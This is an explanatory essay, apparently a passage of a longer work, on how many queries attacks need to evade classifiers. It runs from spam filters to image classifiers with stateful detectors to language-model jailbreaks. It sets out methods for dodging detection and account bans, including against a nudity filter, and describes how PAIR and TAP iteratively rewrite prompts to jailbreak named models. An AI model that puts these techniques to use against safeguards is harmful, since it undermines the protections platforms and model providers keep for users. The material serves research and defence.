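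### The fewest queries any method could use

Nelson and colleagues also proved that every method needs at least *D* or *L* queries in the worst case, whichever is larger. With 1,000 features and 10% accuracy, no attack can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000 queries, while multi-line search needs at most 14,000.

The part of the bound that depends on *L* follows from the halving argument for binary search. In the worst case, each answer from the filter leaves a ratio that is at least the square root of the previous one.

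The part that depends on *D* is geometric. Take a filter with three features and an attacker who has seen two blocked messages besides the ideal one. These three points lie in a common plane. The filter may block a large region around them, or only a thin slab that contains the plane. Both filters would have given the same answers, but only the thin slab leaves an allowed message just off the plane, close to the ideal one. No single message is near-optimal for both filters, so the attacker has to keep testing. With 1,000 features, the same ambiguity remains until the attacker has seen at least 1,000 blocked messages.

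### Costs without corners

The corner test depends on how the attacker measures modification cost. L2 cost is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 100 features by 1 unit each has an L2 cost of 10, the same as changing one feature by 10 units. The L1 cost of the 100 small changes is ten times that of the single large one. L2 suits an attacker who would rather make many slight changes than one glaring change.

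An L2 ball has no corners. If the attacker tests 10 units up and 10 units down along each of 1,000 features and every message is blocked, they have ruled out only a diamond-shaped region. The largest L2 ball that fits inside it has a radius of 10/√1,000, or about 0.32. A message with a cost below 10 might still pass in a direction that combines several features, so the 2,000 tests can guarantee a cost only within a factor of about 32 of the MAC.

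Testing more directions helps, but the number needed soon becomes absurd. To guarantee a cost within 10% of the MAC, each blocked message can account for the directions within about 25 degrees of it. With two features, eight such messages are enough to go all the way around. Nelson and colleagues proved that with *D* features the number is at least

((1 + *ε*)² / ((1 + *ε*)² − 1))^((*D* − 2)/2)

For *ε* = 0.1, this comes to about 1,100 queries with 10 features, 7 million with 20, and 10³⁷⁹ with 1,000. If the goal is relaxed to twice the MAC, the number for 1,000 features is still about 10⁶².

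An attacker with an L2 cost may still find a good message without making this many queries. The filter in the proof blocks everything closer to the ideal message than the passing message the attacker already has. The attacker therefore starts with the best message that can pass, and the enormous number of queries is needed only to rule out a better one. An attacker who doesn't need that certainty could send the message immediately, but would risk missing a much closer one, because another filter that gave the same early answers might let it pass.

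For other cost functions, testing the 2*D* corners is still enough if spreading changes over several features gives a higher cost than under L1. If it gives a lower cost, as with L2 or with L∞, which counts only the largest single change, high accuracy can take exponentially many queries.

### When the passed region is convex

The corner test also fails if the passed region is convex, as with the network monitor that accepts a ball of normal traffic. Suppose the attacker's cost ball is a diamond and the passed region is a small circle to its upper right. As the diamond grows, it first touches the circle along a side. All four corners may still be blocked then, so testing them would not reveal that a message at this cost can pass.

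For this case Nelson and colleagues adapted a randomized method that Bertsimas and Vempala published in 2004. The attacker picks a cost and tests whether any input at or below it passes. Starting from the input they already have, they take a random walk inside the passed region, using queries to avoid stepping outside. The walk eventually produces points spread evenly through the region. If one of them is at or below the chosen cost, the attacker has found an input that passes at that cost.

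Otherwise, they find the center of the sample and cut the region in two with a plane through that center, placed so that every point within the chosen cost lies on one side. They discard the other side, which with high probability contains at least a third of the region, and sample what is left. After enough cuts without success, it is very unlikely that any point within the chosen cost passes.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method makes about *D* cuts, with about *D* samples per cut and *D*³ steps of the walk per sample. That comes to about *D*⁵ queries, or 100,000 for 10 features and 10¹⁵ for 1,000. The attack is efficient in the theoretical sense, because *D*⁵ is a polynomial, but it is impractical against a monitor with 1,000 features, since 10¹⁵ queries would take more than 30 years at a million queries a second.

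Unlike multi-line search, the method handles L2 and other convex cost functions equally well. An attacker who does not know which region is convex can run both searches and keep the result with the lower cost. In 2010 Nelson and colleagues knew of no deterministic polynomial method for a convex passed region.

### Proof requires blocked messages

When a message passes, the attacker knows that the MAC is no higher than that message's cost. To show that no message with a much lower cost would pass, the attacker has to see lower-cost messages blocked. If the provider counts blocked messages against the sender, proving that a message is near-optimal uses up accounts.

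Multi-line search gets nearly all its information from blocked messages. Each round ends as soon as a message passes, so a seven-round search has at most seven passed messages. In the two-feature example, 8 of the 11 queries were blocked. In the worst run with 1,000 features, every corner is blocked in every round. The attacker then sends 14,000 messages, all flagged, and learns that their starting message was already within 10% of the best. At the invented webmail provider described earlier, which closes an account after 50 flagged messages, that would use up 280 accounts.

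A better search could reduce this number, but not to zero. In the argument about the plane and the thin slab, only blocked messages help the attacker tell the two filters apart, because both filters pass the messages that get through. Against the worst filter with 1,000 features, an attacker therefore needs at least 1,000 flagged queries to be sure of being near the MAC, no matter how many unflagged ones they send.

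A spammer can avoid most of these flags by giving up the guarantee and searching only along the straight line from their ideal message to the one that passes. In the main example, this takes seven queries and ends with a message very close to the boundary. That message may be much further from the ideal than the best message that passes, but the spammer may have no reason to care if it still sells the product.

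The queries of a multi-line search also resemble one another, because each is the intended message with a single feature changed. Nelson and colleagues mention in a footnote that starting from the intended message makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer, and that many real attackers would need to be covert. They left this out of the analysis because they wanted to study the best possible attack.

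### Queries as a second cost

Nelson and colleagues' position paper *Classifier Evasion* put more emphasis on suspicion. It described the number of queries as a second cost alongside modification cost, because more queries take more resources and look more like malicious behavior. Attackers can make themselves less conspicuous by using more accounts or sending queries more slowly, but this takes extra skill and computing power.

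Nelson and colleagues imagined an attacker who can query a filter only a limited number of times and must then send the best message found. The defender must provide a filter that takes more queries to evade than the attacker can make. The researchers therefore regarded a proven minimum number of queries as significant evidence of security.

The value of that evidence depends on how well the provider can enforce the query limit. A filter that takes at least 1,000 queries to evade is secure against a spammer who can send only 500. But if each account allows 500 queries and new accounts are free, the spammer can reach 1,000 with two accounts. The formal problem does not cover this, because it counts every query equally and does not include accounts that a spammer could lose.

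### Open questions about more realistic filters

The 2010 bounds assume conditions that favor the attacker. The filter never changes during the attack and always gives the same answer to the same input. The attacker knows which features the filter uses, sees every verdict and can test any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues did not try their algorithms on a working filter, and they expected real attackers to have trouble using them. The position paper lists ten open questions, half of which concern what happens when the model changes.

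One of these involves attackers who see the filter's score as well as its verdict, a case the position paper solves only for linear filters. Another involves attackers who have some of the filter's training data, or similar data, and can train their own filter. If the two filters provably had similar MACs, attackers could use their own to rule out low-cost messages without querying the target. They would then avoid many of the blocked queries, which are the harder part of the search. Nelson and colleagues suggested this approach but did not prove a bound on the difference between the MACs.

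A randomized filter may pass a message on one attempt and block it on the next, for instance when the message's score is close to the threshold. The MAC therefore needs a new definition for these filters. Nelson and colleagues proposed combining a message's modification cost with its chance of getting through, weighted by how much the attacker cares about each. They expected randomized filters to be harder to evade because each answer carries less information, but nobody had proved that evading them takes more queries.

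*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a later analysis of how much randomness a defender should use when choosing among classifiers. The best policy tended to be either choosing at random regardless of the classifiers' accuracy or not randomizing at all.

The search algorithms choose points in feature space, but a spammer has to send an actual email. Some points do not correspond to any email, such as one with a negative number of exclamation marks. Even when a suitable email exists, the spammer has to work out how to write it, and adding a sentence to change one feature usually changes others as well. Nelson and colleagues asked how an attacker could evade a classifier with queries that only approximate the intended ones.

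The remaining variant is a filter that retrains on the messages it receives, including the attacker's tests. If the provider labels all the tests as spam, the filter may learn to block similar messages too. But some of the tests look like legitimate mail, and training on them as spam would teach the filter to block genuine messages. A spammer could do this deliberately to make the filter useless. Nelson and colleagues asked whether and how quickly such a filter would settle on the right boundary, or whether an attacker could mislead it and evade it at the same time.

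The other five questions keep the original model and concern its limits. One is how to find upper and lower bounds that match. Another is for which filters copying the boundary is no harder than evasion. Nelson and colleagues had shown that copying and evasion take the same number of queries for linear filters, but that copying is strictly harder for convex-inducing filters in general.

The rest concern filters that have no convex region. Support vector machines, a popular classifier at the time, can have curved boundaries that leave neither side convex. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker might exploit the fact that a few training examples sometimes determine the whole boundary. They doubted that any search could guarantee a near-optimal message without some structure like this, because a blocked region may contain small pockets of messages that pass. One of these pockets could be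 extremely close to the ideal message, and an attacker could see messages all around it blocked without learning that it was there.

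## Attacks on neural networks and the higher cost of flagged queries, 2017 to 2025

Nelson and colleagues' searches don't carry over to neural image classifiers, because neither side of a network's boundary has to be convex. Attackers have mostly given up on guarantees and look for a small enough change that makes the network misclassify a picture.

Suppose a social network uses a classifier to block nudity in uploaded photographs, and an attacker wants to post a photograph it blocks. The modification cost is the size of the change to the photograph. Researchers usually measure it by L2 distance or by L∞, the largest change to any single color value. They call an altered photograph that fools the classifier an adversarial example. If the attacker learns only which class the classifier assigns, the attack is decision-based.

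### Following the boundary

The attacker begins with the photograph they want to post and any picture that passes, such as a landscape. They blend the two and use binary search to find the blend closest to the photograph that still passes. This first blend usually looks too much like the landscape to be useful.

To find a better direction, the attacker adds a different pattern of faint random noise to the blend in each query and notes which versions pass. Near the boundary, about half do. If versions with a darker top left corner pass more often than those with a lighter one, darkening that corner probably moves the picture further into the passing region. The attacker estimates the best direction for all the pixels at once by flipping the sign of the blocked noise patterns and averaging them with the rest. They take a step in that direction, which leaves room to move back toward the original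 photograph, and use another binary search to find the boundary again. After many rounds, the picture looks almost the same as the photograph and still passes.

Debenedetti and colleagues compare five attacks that follow this pattern or a simpler version of it. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, takes small random steps and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original without getting it blocked. OPT measures the distance to the boundary along many random directions, using a separate binary search for each. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump spend only one query on each random direction, to check whether it is better or worse than the current one. This gives a cruder answer for each direction but lets the attacker try many more directions with the same number of queries. RayS changes every color value by the same amount, up or down. It then reverses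 the changes in one rectangle at a time and keeps a reversal if it allows a smaller change overall.

### From 100,000 queries to a few hundred

The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. They ran it and its successors against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if the network assigned any wrong class. A query counted as flagged if the network still put the picture in its original class. The table gives the median number of queries each attack took to bring the typical change down to a set size.

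| Attack | Size of change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

An L2 distance of 10, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel color image, changes each color value by six to seven of its 255 levels. An L∞ distance of 8/255 means no value changes by more than eight levels.

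The drop from 100,000 queries to 1,752 overstates the progress, because the test changed as well as the attacks. With improved settings and a fixed stopping point, the Boundary Attack took only 4,555 queries in the later test, 2.6 times as many as HopSkipJump.

The counts are also much higher when the attacker needs one particular wrong class. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ImageNet, with a different limit on how much the image could change. The median HopSkipJump attack took 12,625 queries and the median Boundary Attack took 69,509. A nudity filter has only two classes that matter, so the lower counts for attacks that accept any wrong class are probably the better guide to evading one.

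A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value is a feature, an attacker may need at least 150,528 queries to guarantee a near-optimal change, according to Nelson and colleagues' lower bound. HopSkipJump uses only about one query for every 86 values because it does not guarantee a near-optimal change, and because a trained network is unlikely to be the proof's worst case.

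### How many queries a secret training set is worth

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries any attack on a trained classifier must make. They placed attackers on a scale from knowing nothing about the classifier to knowing everything about it, and used the number of queries to set an attacker's position on that scale.

The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the distribution of inputs and the correct label of every input. Only the training set and any random choices made in training are hidden. After making their queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for changing every possible input, within a limit on the size of each change. The plan succeeds if it fools the classifier on at least half as many inputs as the best plan designed with full knowledge. The query complexity is the smallest number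 of queries that lets some attacker succeed with 99% probability over the choice of training set.

Głuch and Urbanke proved that

queries ≥ log₂((1 − *κ*) / *s*)

where *κ* is the acceptable chance of failure and *s* is the largest share of possible classifiers that any single plan works against. The reason is a matter of counting. With *q* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^*q* combinations of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^*q* different plans. If each plan works against at most a share *s* of the classifiers, all of them together cover at most 2^*q* × *s*. To succeed with probability 1 − *κ*, the attacker needs this product to be at least 1 − *κ*.

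If the best single plan works against one possible classifier in a million, the bound is 20 queries. For the bound to reach 1,000 queries, the best plan would have to work against only about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Głuch and Urbanke describe this variety among possible classifiers as the entropy of the decision boundary. The more the boundary depends on the particular training set, the less an attacker can know about it in advance.

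They illustrated the effect with points on two parallel lines, one for each class. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each point the label of the closest training example, so it makes mistakes wherever the training examples leave a gap on one line. An attacker who finds a gap at one end learns almost nothing about gaps at the other, and therefore needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to come close to the best possible result. If the classifier is a straight line instead, the attacker can locate it with two binary searches, however many training examples there are.

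Głuch and Urbanke also studied a simple kind of neural network that has to tell apart two concentric spheres in *d* dimensions. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which about *d*² numbers describe completely, so they expect about *d*² queries to be enough for an attack. They proved that an attack needs at least a number of queries proportional to *d*, but only for a simplified model of the network's errors.

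They also proved that, for some learning algorithms, greater accuracy raises the minimum number of queries. The bound is log₂(*η* / 3*Cδ*), where *δ* is the classifier's ordinary error rate, *η* is the share of inputs that an attacker with full knowledge could exploit, and *C* allows for errors that fall on some inputs more often than others. In an earlier experiment with spheres in 500 dimensions, a network made an estimated one error in 10²⁰, yet a small change could fool it on half of all inputs. With those figures and *C* = 1, the bound is only 64 queries. To raise the bound by one query, the developer must halve the error rate.

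A developer can also add randomness to any existing classifier using Głuch and Urbanke's method, which at most doubles the error rate. The minimum number of queries it guarantees is proportional to the gap between the classes, divided by the size of the attacker's change and by the square root of the number of features. For a picture with 150,528 values, ignoring the constant factor, the method would guarantee 10 queries only for changes about 3,900 times smaller than the gap.

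None of these results gives a minimum number of queries for the networks that HopSkipJump and RayS attack. The bound also applies to a plan for attacking a large share of all inputs, whereas the social network's attacker cares about one photograph and can use every query on it. A nearest-neighbor classifier that takes thousands of queries to attack everywhere may take only a few to attack at one point, since only the nearby training examples matter there. If the training set leaks, an attacker with enough computing power can train an identical copy and needs no queries, unless training involved randomness.

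### Banning accounts that send similar pictures

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that providers check the history of queries rather than judge each query alone. Decision-based attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do.

In Chen and colleagues' design, the provider stores each user's recent queries and compares every new picture with the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If the average distance is below a threshold, the provider cancels the account. Shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixels, so an attacker could easily evade a direct pixel comparison. To prevent this, they trained a second network to condense each picture into 256 numbers that stay much the same when someone shifts, rotates or brightens it. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

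They measured each attack by the number of accounts it used up. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. Both work out to about one detection every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate when the provider needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. An attacker who makes no effort to hide therefore loses one account about every 51 queries, so an attack that took 1,752 queries would use up about 34 accounts.

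Chen and colleagues then tried to beat their own defense with an attack they called query blinding. The attacker alters each picture before sending it, for example by changing the brightness, so that the queries look less alike but the classifier's answers stay informative. The best version, which used a network trained to make these alterations, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered an average of 97 detections, or one every 138 queries. When the provider compared pixels directly instead of using its own trained network, the same attack triggered only 12 detections.

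They also considered an attacker who has a single account and knows when the next query would trigger a detection. This attacker can wait for the provider to delete the old queries. If the provider keeps them for 100 hours, 97 waits take more than a year. If the provider keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push the old ones out by submitting unrelated pictures. At the $1.50 per thousand queries that Google charged for image classification, this would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500.

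The defense protects only particular pictures, so an attacker who will accept any mistake can send unrelated pictures until the classifier mislabels one. This takes about 13 tries on average if the classifier is 92% accurate.

### Comparing queries across accounts

Li and colleagues thought bans a weak response, because attackers often control many accounts and can resume an attack from another one. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the earlier defense by Chen and colleagues flagged fewer than 2% of queries, because it clears its stored queries after each detection. Attackers who carried on after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Chen and colleagues would have accepted that a persistent attacker gets through. They relied on the price of a new account, and the two groups disagree mainly about how high that price is.

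Blacklight, which Li and colleagues designed, compares each query with all stored queries, regardless of who sent them. Comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million others took them 23 minutes, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead. It rounds the picture's color values, runs a window along the picture, and applies a one-way hash function that turns each short stretch into a number that is hard to convert back. Blacklight keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint. If more than 25 match the fingerprint of any earlier picture, the provider refuses to classify the new one.

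The provider doesn't ban anyone, so a legitimate user who triggers a false alarm has only that one query refused. When the threshold was set at half the numbers, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures caused a false alarm.

In tests with five attacks on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attack. Detection usually took two to seven queries, although the Boundary Attack, which starts far from the original image, averaged up to 48 queries before it was detected. Blacklight then refused more than 95% of the queries in most attacks, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The provider has to clear the stored fingerprints periodically, and an attacker could resume after each clearing. If the provider cleared them daily, the fastest of the five attacks would take about three years.

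Blacklight detected 100% of HopSkipJump attacks, but 40% when Li and colleagues allowed changes to the picture four times as large. This weakness matters for the social network, whose attacker may not care if the photograph looks slightly damaged.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

In 2023, researchers showed that attackers could defeat this kind of defense by adapting to it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker queries the system to probe the detector as well as the classifier, and adds enough random variation to the pictures that they no longer count as similar. A provider can respond by treating less similar pictures as a match, but this also flags more ordinary users.

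*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proved that similarity detectors in general face this choice. In its simplest model, the detector rounds every feature to the nearest whole number and flags a query if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. Suppose there is one feature, and the detector is allowed to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary queries. If the attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the detector can catch at most 69% of the attack queries. That limit falls to 39% if the standard deviation is 1.

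They tested the same relation with Blacklight's fingerprints and those of a similar system, PIHA, on a million pictures from each of two collections. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant flagging more ordinary pictures, and this trade-off worsened for the defender as the noise increased. But the attacker can add only so much noise before it hides the boundary. In Li and colleagues' tests, the heaviest noise made all five attacks fail.

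Lee and colleagues found another way past Blacklight that needed far less probing than OARS. Blacklight's fingerprints give only a quick approximation of how similar two pictures look, so an attacker can make pictures that look similar but have dissimilar fingerprints. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues designed a detector that randomly chooses which parts of a picture to compare and keeps the choice secret.

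Their detector also checks how the classifier's scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores. Frames from a security camera can set off a similarity detector because they look alike, but their scores lack this pattern. With both checks, the detector identified up to 100% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 97% and 42% for the best earlier system in their tests. It also remained effective against OARS.

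A false alarm rate of 6% would still be a problem where attacks are rare. If one sequence in a thousand came from an attacker, the provider would flag about 60 legitimate sequences for every one from an attacker. It could reasonably refuse a few queries on that evidence, but would struggle to justify automatic bans.

### The cost of a flag

Many providers already have a simpler way to catch attackers, which is to count how often each account uploads something the classifier blocks. Debenedetti and colleagues designed their measure of cost for this kind of enforcement:

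cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

Every query incurs the base cost, which covers bandwidth, fees and the delays a provider imposes on heavy users. A flagged query incurs an additional cost. If that additional cost is zero, the formula reduces to the usual count of queries.

The existing attacks made many flagged queries, because about half the queries in a binary search land on the flagged side of the boundary, as do about half of those that add random noise to a point on the boundary. The attacks were not designed to avoid flags, although those that made fewer queries in total also had fewer flagged.

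Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flags by drawing on a puzzle about dropping eggs from a building to find the highest floor from which an egg survives. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. In the attack, a flagged query corresponds to a broken egg, the bottom floor to the picture that passes, and the top floor to the original photograph.

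Suppose there are 10,000 small steps between the two pictures. A binary search finds the boundary in about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. An attacker who moves one step at a time from the passing picture needs up to 10,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. An attacker who can accept two flags takes steps of 100 until a picture is flagged, then goes back to the last one that passed and takes single steps until another is flagged. This takes at most about 200 queries.

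The step-by-step search reduces flagged queries only when the attacker is measuring a distance. When the attacker tests random noise patterns, each query tries a new direction, and the attacker can't predict which half will be flagged. Such tests made up 93% of HopSkipJump's queries, so the search could do little to reduce its flagged queries. OPT, which had been the least efficient L2 attack in the comparison, spent 98% of its queries on measuring distances. With the step-by-step search, its flagged queries fell from 4,975 to 686, a factor of 7.3, while its unflagged queries rose by a factor of 352.

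To make HopSkipJump stealthier, Debenedetti and colleagues replaced its noise tests with OPT's distance measurements. This cut its flags by a factor of about 1.6 but multiplied its unflagged queries by about 1,400. They also proved that OPT's way of estimating directions needs fewer flags than HopSkipJump's, by a factor that grows as *d*², where *d* is the number of features. The proof ignores constant factors, so it gives little indication of the saving in practice. On ImageNet, the stealthy version of OPT reduced flags by a factor of only 1.4 compared with ordinary HopSkipJump.

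### When the cheapest attack changes

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the cost of a query and the extra cost of a flag. The table applies the formula to the median counts on ImageNet, at a tenth of a cent per query and an extra $1 or $10 per flag. The totals for the stealthy versions are calculated from the reported factors.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost at $1 per flag | Cost at $10 per flag |
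|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | $4,980 | $49,760 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | $950 | $9,530 |
| Stealthy OPT | about 1,675,000 | 686 | $2,360 | $8,530 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | about 1,134,000 | 611 | $1,750 | $7,240 |

At $1 per flag, ordinary HopSkipJump is the cheapest attack. Its stealthy version saves $342 in flags but costs over $1,100 more in queries. At $10 per flag, the saving rises to about $3,420, and stealthy HopSkipJump and stealthy OPT are both cheaper than ordinary HopSkipJump. Stealthy HopSkipJump becomes cheaper than the ordinary version once a flag costs about 3,300 times as much as a query. Stealthy OPT becomes cheaper than ordinary HopSkipJump at about 6,300 times.

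The real ratio may well be in this range. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from the published rules of two social networks that a flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them upload 1,000 photographs to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed to mean five to ten. Ordinary HopSkipJump costs less than the stealthy attacks at the lower end of the estimate and more at the upper end, so the estimate is too wide to settle which L2 attack a rational attacker would use.

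The choice is easier for L∞ attacks. RayS needed 1.8 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones when it used the two-flag search and stopped each search once it had found a worthwhile improvement. This version is better than the original regardless of how much weight the attacker gives to flagged queries relative to unflagged ones.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labeled as unsafe. The ordinary attack took 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while a stealthy version took 311, of which 79 were flagged. The changes to the pictures were visible but left the content recognizable. The detector was a paid service that charged the same for every query, flagged or not, so neither attack lost any accounts. On a platform that restricted each account after seven violations, the ordinary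 attack would have used 25 accounts and the stealthy one 12.

### Searching at any price ratio

The stealthy attacks treat unflagged queries as free, which *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) criticizes as unrealistic. Twitter, for example, limits each account to 2,400 posts a day. If it also suspended accounts after ten violations, stealthy HopSkipJump's 611 flagged posts would use up 62 accounts, compared with 96 for the ordinary attack. But sending the stealthy attack's 1.1 million unflagged posts in one day would take 472 accounts. With only 62, an attacker would need eight days.

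Salmani and colleagues designed a search for the case where one flagged query counts as much as *c* unflagged ones. It tests a point 1/(*c* + 1) of the way from the passing picture to the blocked one. When *c* is 1, this is an ordinary binary search. As *c* grows, the search tests points closer to the passing picture, until it becomes the step-by-step search.

Suppose a flagged query costs 9, an unflagged one costs 1, and there are 1,000 steps between the two pictures. A binary search makes about ten queries, half of them flagged, for an average cost of about 50. Going one step at a time costs just over 500 on average. The new search first tests a point a tenth of the way along, which the classifier will probably pass, and repeats this in the remaining interval. It makes about 21 queries, of which about two are flagged, and costs about 38. The saving grows as the cost of a flagged query rises.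 When a flagged query cost 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, Salmani and colleagues found that binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method.

They also reduced flags in the noise tests, which earlier stealthy attacks had replaced altogether. The attacker moves a short distance from the boundary into the passing region before adding noise, so that fewer than half of the noisy versions are flagged. Because the flagged versions are rarer, each provides more information and gets more weight in the average. Moving too far would make the estimate worse, because the noise would rarely push a version across the boundary. Together, the two changes cut the total cost by up to 40% compared with earlier attacks, depending on the prices and the classifier.

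These reductions in flags assume that the provider flags a picture only for its content. An attacker who approaches the boundary in small steps sends many almost identical pictures that pass the content check, and a detector such as Blacklight would flag many of them for their similarity. Debenedetti and colleagues left such detectors out of their definition of a flag, but noted that it could be extended to include them. If a provider checked both content and similarity, an attack with a million cautious queries could draw far more flags than an ordinary one with 1,752.

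## Attacker language models that revise their own prompts, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR often needed fewer than twenty queries to jailbreak a language model. Its attacker model reads the target's last answer, writes a short note on why the prompt failed and what to change, and writes another prompt. HopSkipJump, by contrast, takes more than a thousand queries to fool an image classifier because it tests random noise patterns, each of which gives little information about how to change the image next.

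### The claim of twenty queries

PAIR's judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the original experiments the judge was GPT-4, and only a score of 10 counted as a jailbreak. The attacker model was Vicuna-13B, a small open model with fewer safeguards than most. Chao and colleagues also considered Llama 2, but found it unsuitable because it often refused harmless prompts.

For each request, PAIR ran 20 separate conversations of up to three prompts each, for a maximum of 60 queries. Chao and colleagues preferred many short conversations because, in their tests on GPT-3.5, the first or second prompt was the most likely to work. In conversations of more than 50 prompts, the attacker model tended to get stuck in a loop.

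PAIR was tested on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests, many of them near-duplicates. The reported averages cover only successful runs. The last two columns of the table also include failed runs, at 60 queries each.

| Target | Requests jailbroken | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all runs | Queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 11.9 | 11.9 | 12 |
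| PaLM 2 | 72% | 14.6 | 27.3 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | 33.1 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | 33.4 | 56 |
| Llama 2 | 10% | 33.8 | 57.4 | 570 |
| Claude 2 | 6% | 17.7 | 57.5 | 960 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 6% | 28.0 | 58.1 | 970 |

The "twenty queries" figure describes successful runs, mostly on four models from 2023. One of the four, Vicuna, was also the attacker model. Llama 2 and the two Claude models resisted most attempts, and the average query count for each Claude model comes from only three jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues thought Llama 2's extensive safety training might explain its resistance.

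Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of seemingly random characters to a request. GCG uses the target model's weights to work out which changes to the string should make the model more likely to comply, then tests them in large batches. With 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, it made 256,000 queries per request. Another of their tables gives 5,120 queries for the same success rates, so GCG used somewhere between 430 and 21,500 times as many queries as PAIR on Vicuna.

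The difference in running time was much smaller, probably because checking a GCG candidate takes a model far less computation than writing an answer. PAIR took about five minutes on average and GCG about 150. GCG did much better than PAIR against Llama 2, succeeding on 54% of requests. However, an attacker can't run GCG directly on a model whose weights are secret, which ruled out the five closed models in the table.

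### Searching several prompts at once

PAIR continues each conversation even if the attacker model has drifted onto another subject. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, a program that checks for this drift. Its attacker model writes four new versions of each prompt, and before any reach the target, an evaluator model discards those that no longer ask for what the attacker wants. The target answers the remaining prompts, the evaluator scores the answers, and TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

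The search stops at the first jailbreak or after ten rounds. If the evaluator discarded no prompts as off-topic, a failed search would take 4 queries in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 340. Against Llama 2, TAP averaged only 66 queries even though it succeeded on just 4% of requests, so the evaluator must have removed most of the prompts.

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP and PAIR on the same 50 AdvBench requests. TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of them, averaging 28.8 queries, and PAIR on 60%, averaging 39.6. PAIR's average is more than twice what Chao and colleagues had reported for GPT-4, apparently because Mehrotra and colleagues included failed runs. Against Llama 2, PAIR never succeeded but still averaged exactly 60 queries.

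TAP sometimes used more queries than PAIR. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116 queries and PAIR averaged 55, but TAP succeeded on 60% of requests, compared with 24% for PAIR. TAP therefore used slightly fewer queries per jailbreak, about 194 compared with PAIR's 229.

The TAP paper also reports tests with each part of the program removed in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full program succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic check, the average rose to 55.4 queries and the success rate fell to 72%. TAP keeps only ten prompts per round, so off-topic prompts can displace on-topic ones. When the attacker model wrote only one revision of a prompt at a time, the success rate fell to 48%, even though the program got 40 separate attempts at each request.

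The query figures are less reliable for a further test in which Llama Guard screened the answers. PAIR's listed results against Llama 2 in that test are a 4% success rate and an average of 15.7 queries. If failed runs had counted as 60 queries, the average would have been at least 57. So at least some of the PAIR averages in that test must use a different counting rule from the TAP averages beside them.

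### Why a few dozen queries can be enough

Lowd and Meek's spammer, using a dictionary, needed a median of 119,000 queries to evade the maximum entropy filter. PAIR's successful runs against GPT-4 averaged fewer than 17 queries. The two attackers had different goals and started with different knowledge, so these figures don't establish that language models are easier to evade than spam filters.

The spammer was looking for a message that would evade the classifier with close to the smallest possible change. That takes many queries, at least one per feature according to Nelson and colleagues, because the search has to rule out better messages. PAIR, by contrast, stops at the first prompt that works, however long or contrived. None of the jailbreak experiments described here measured how many queries it takes to find a prompt with a near-minimal change.

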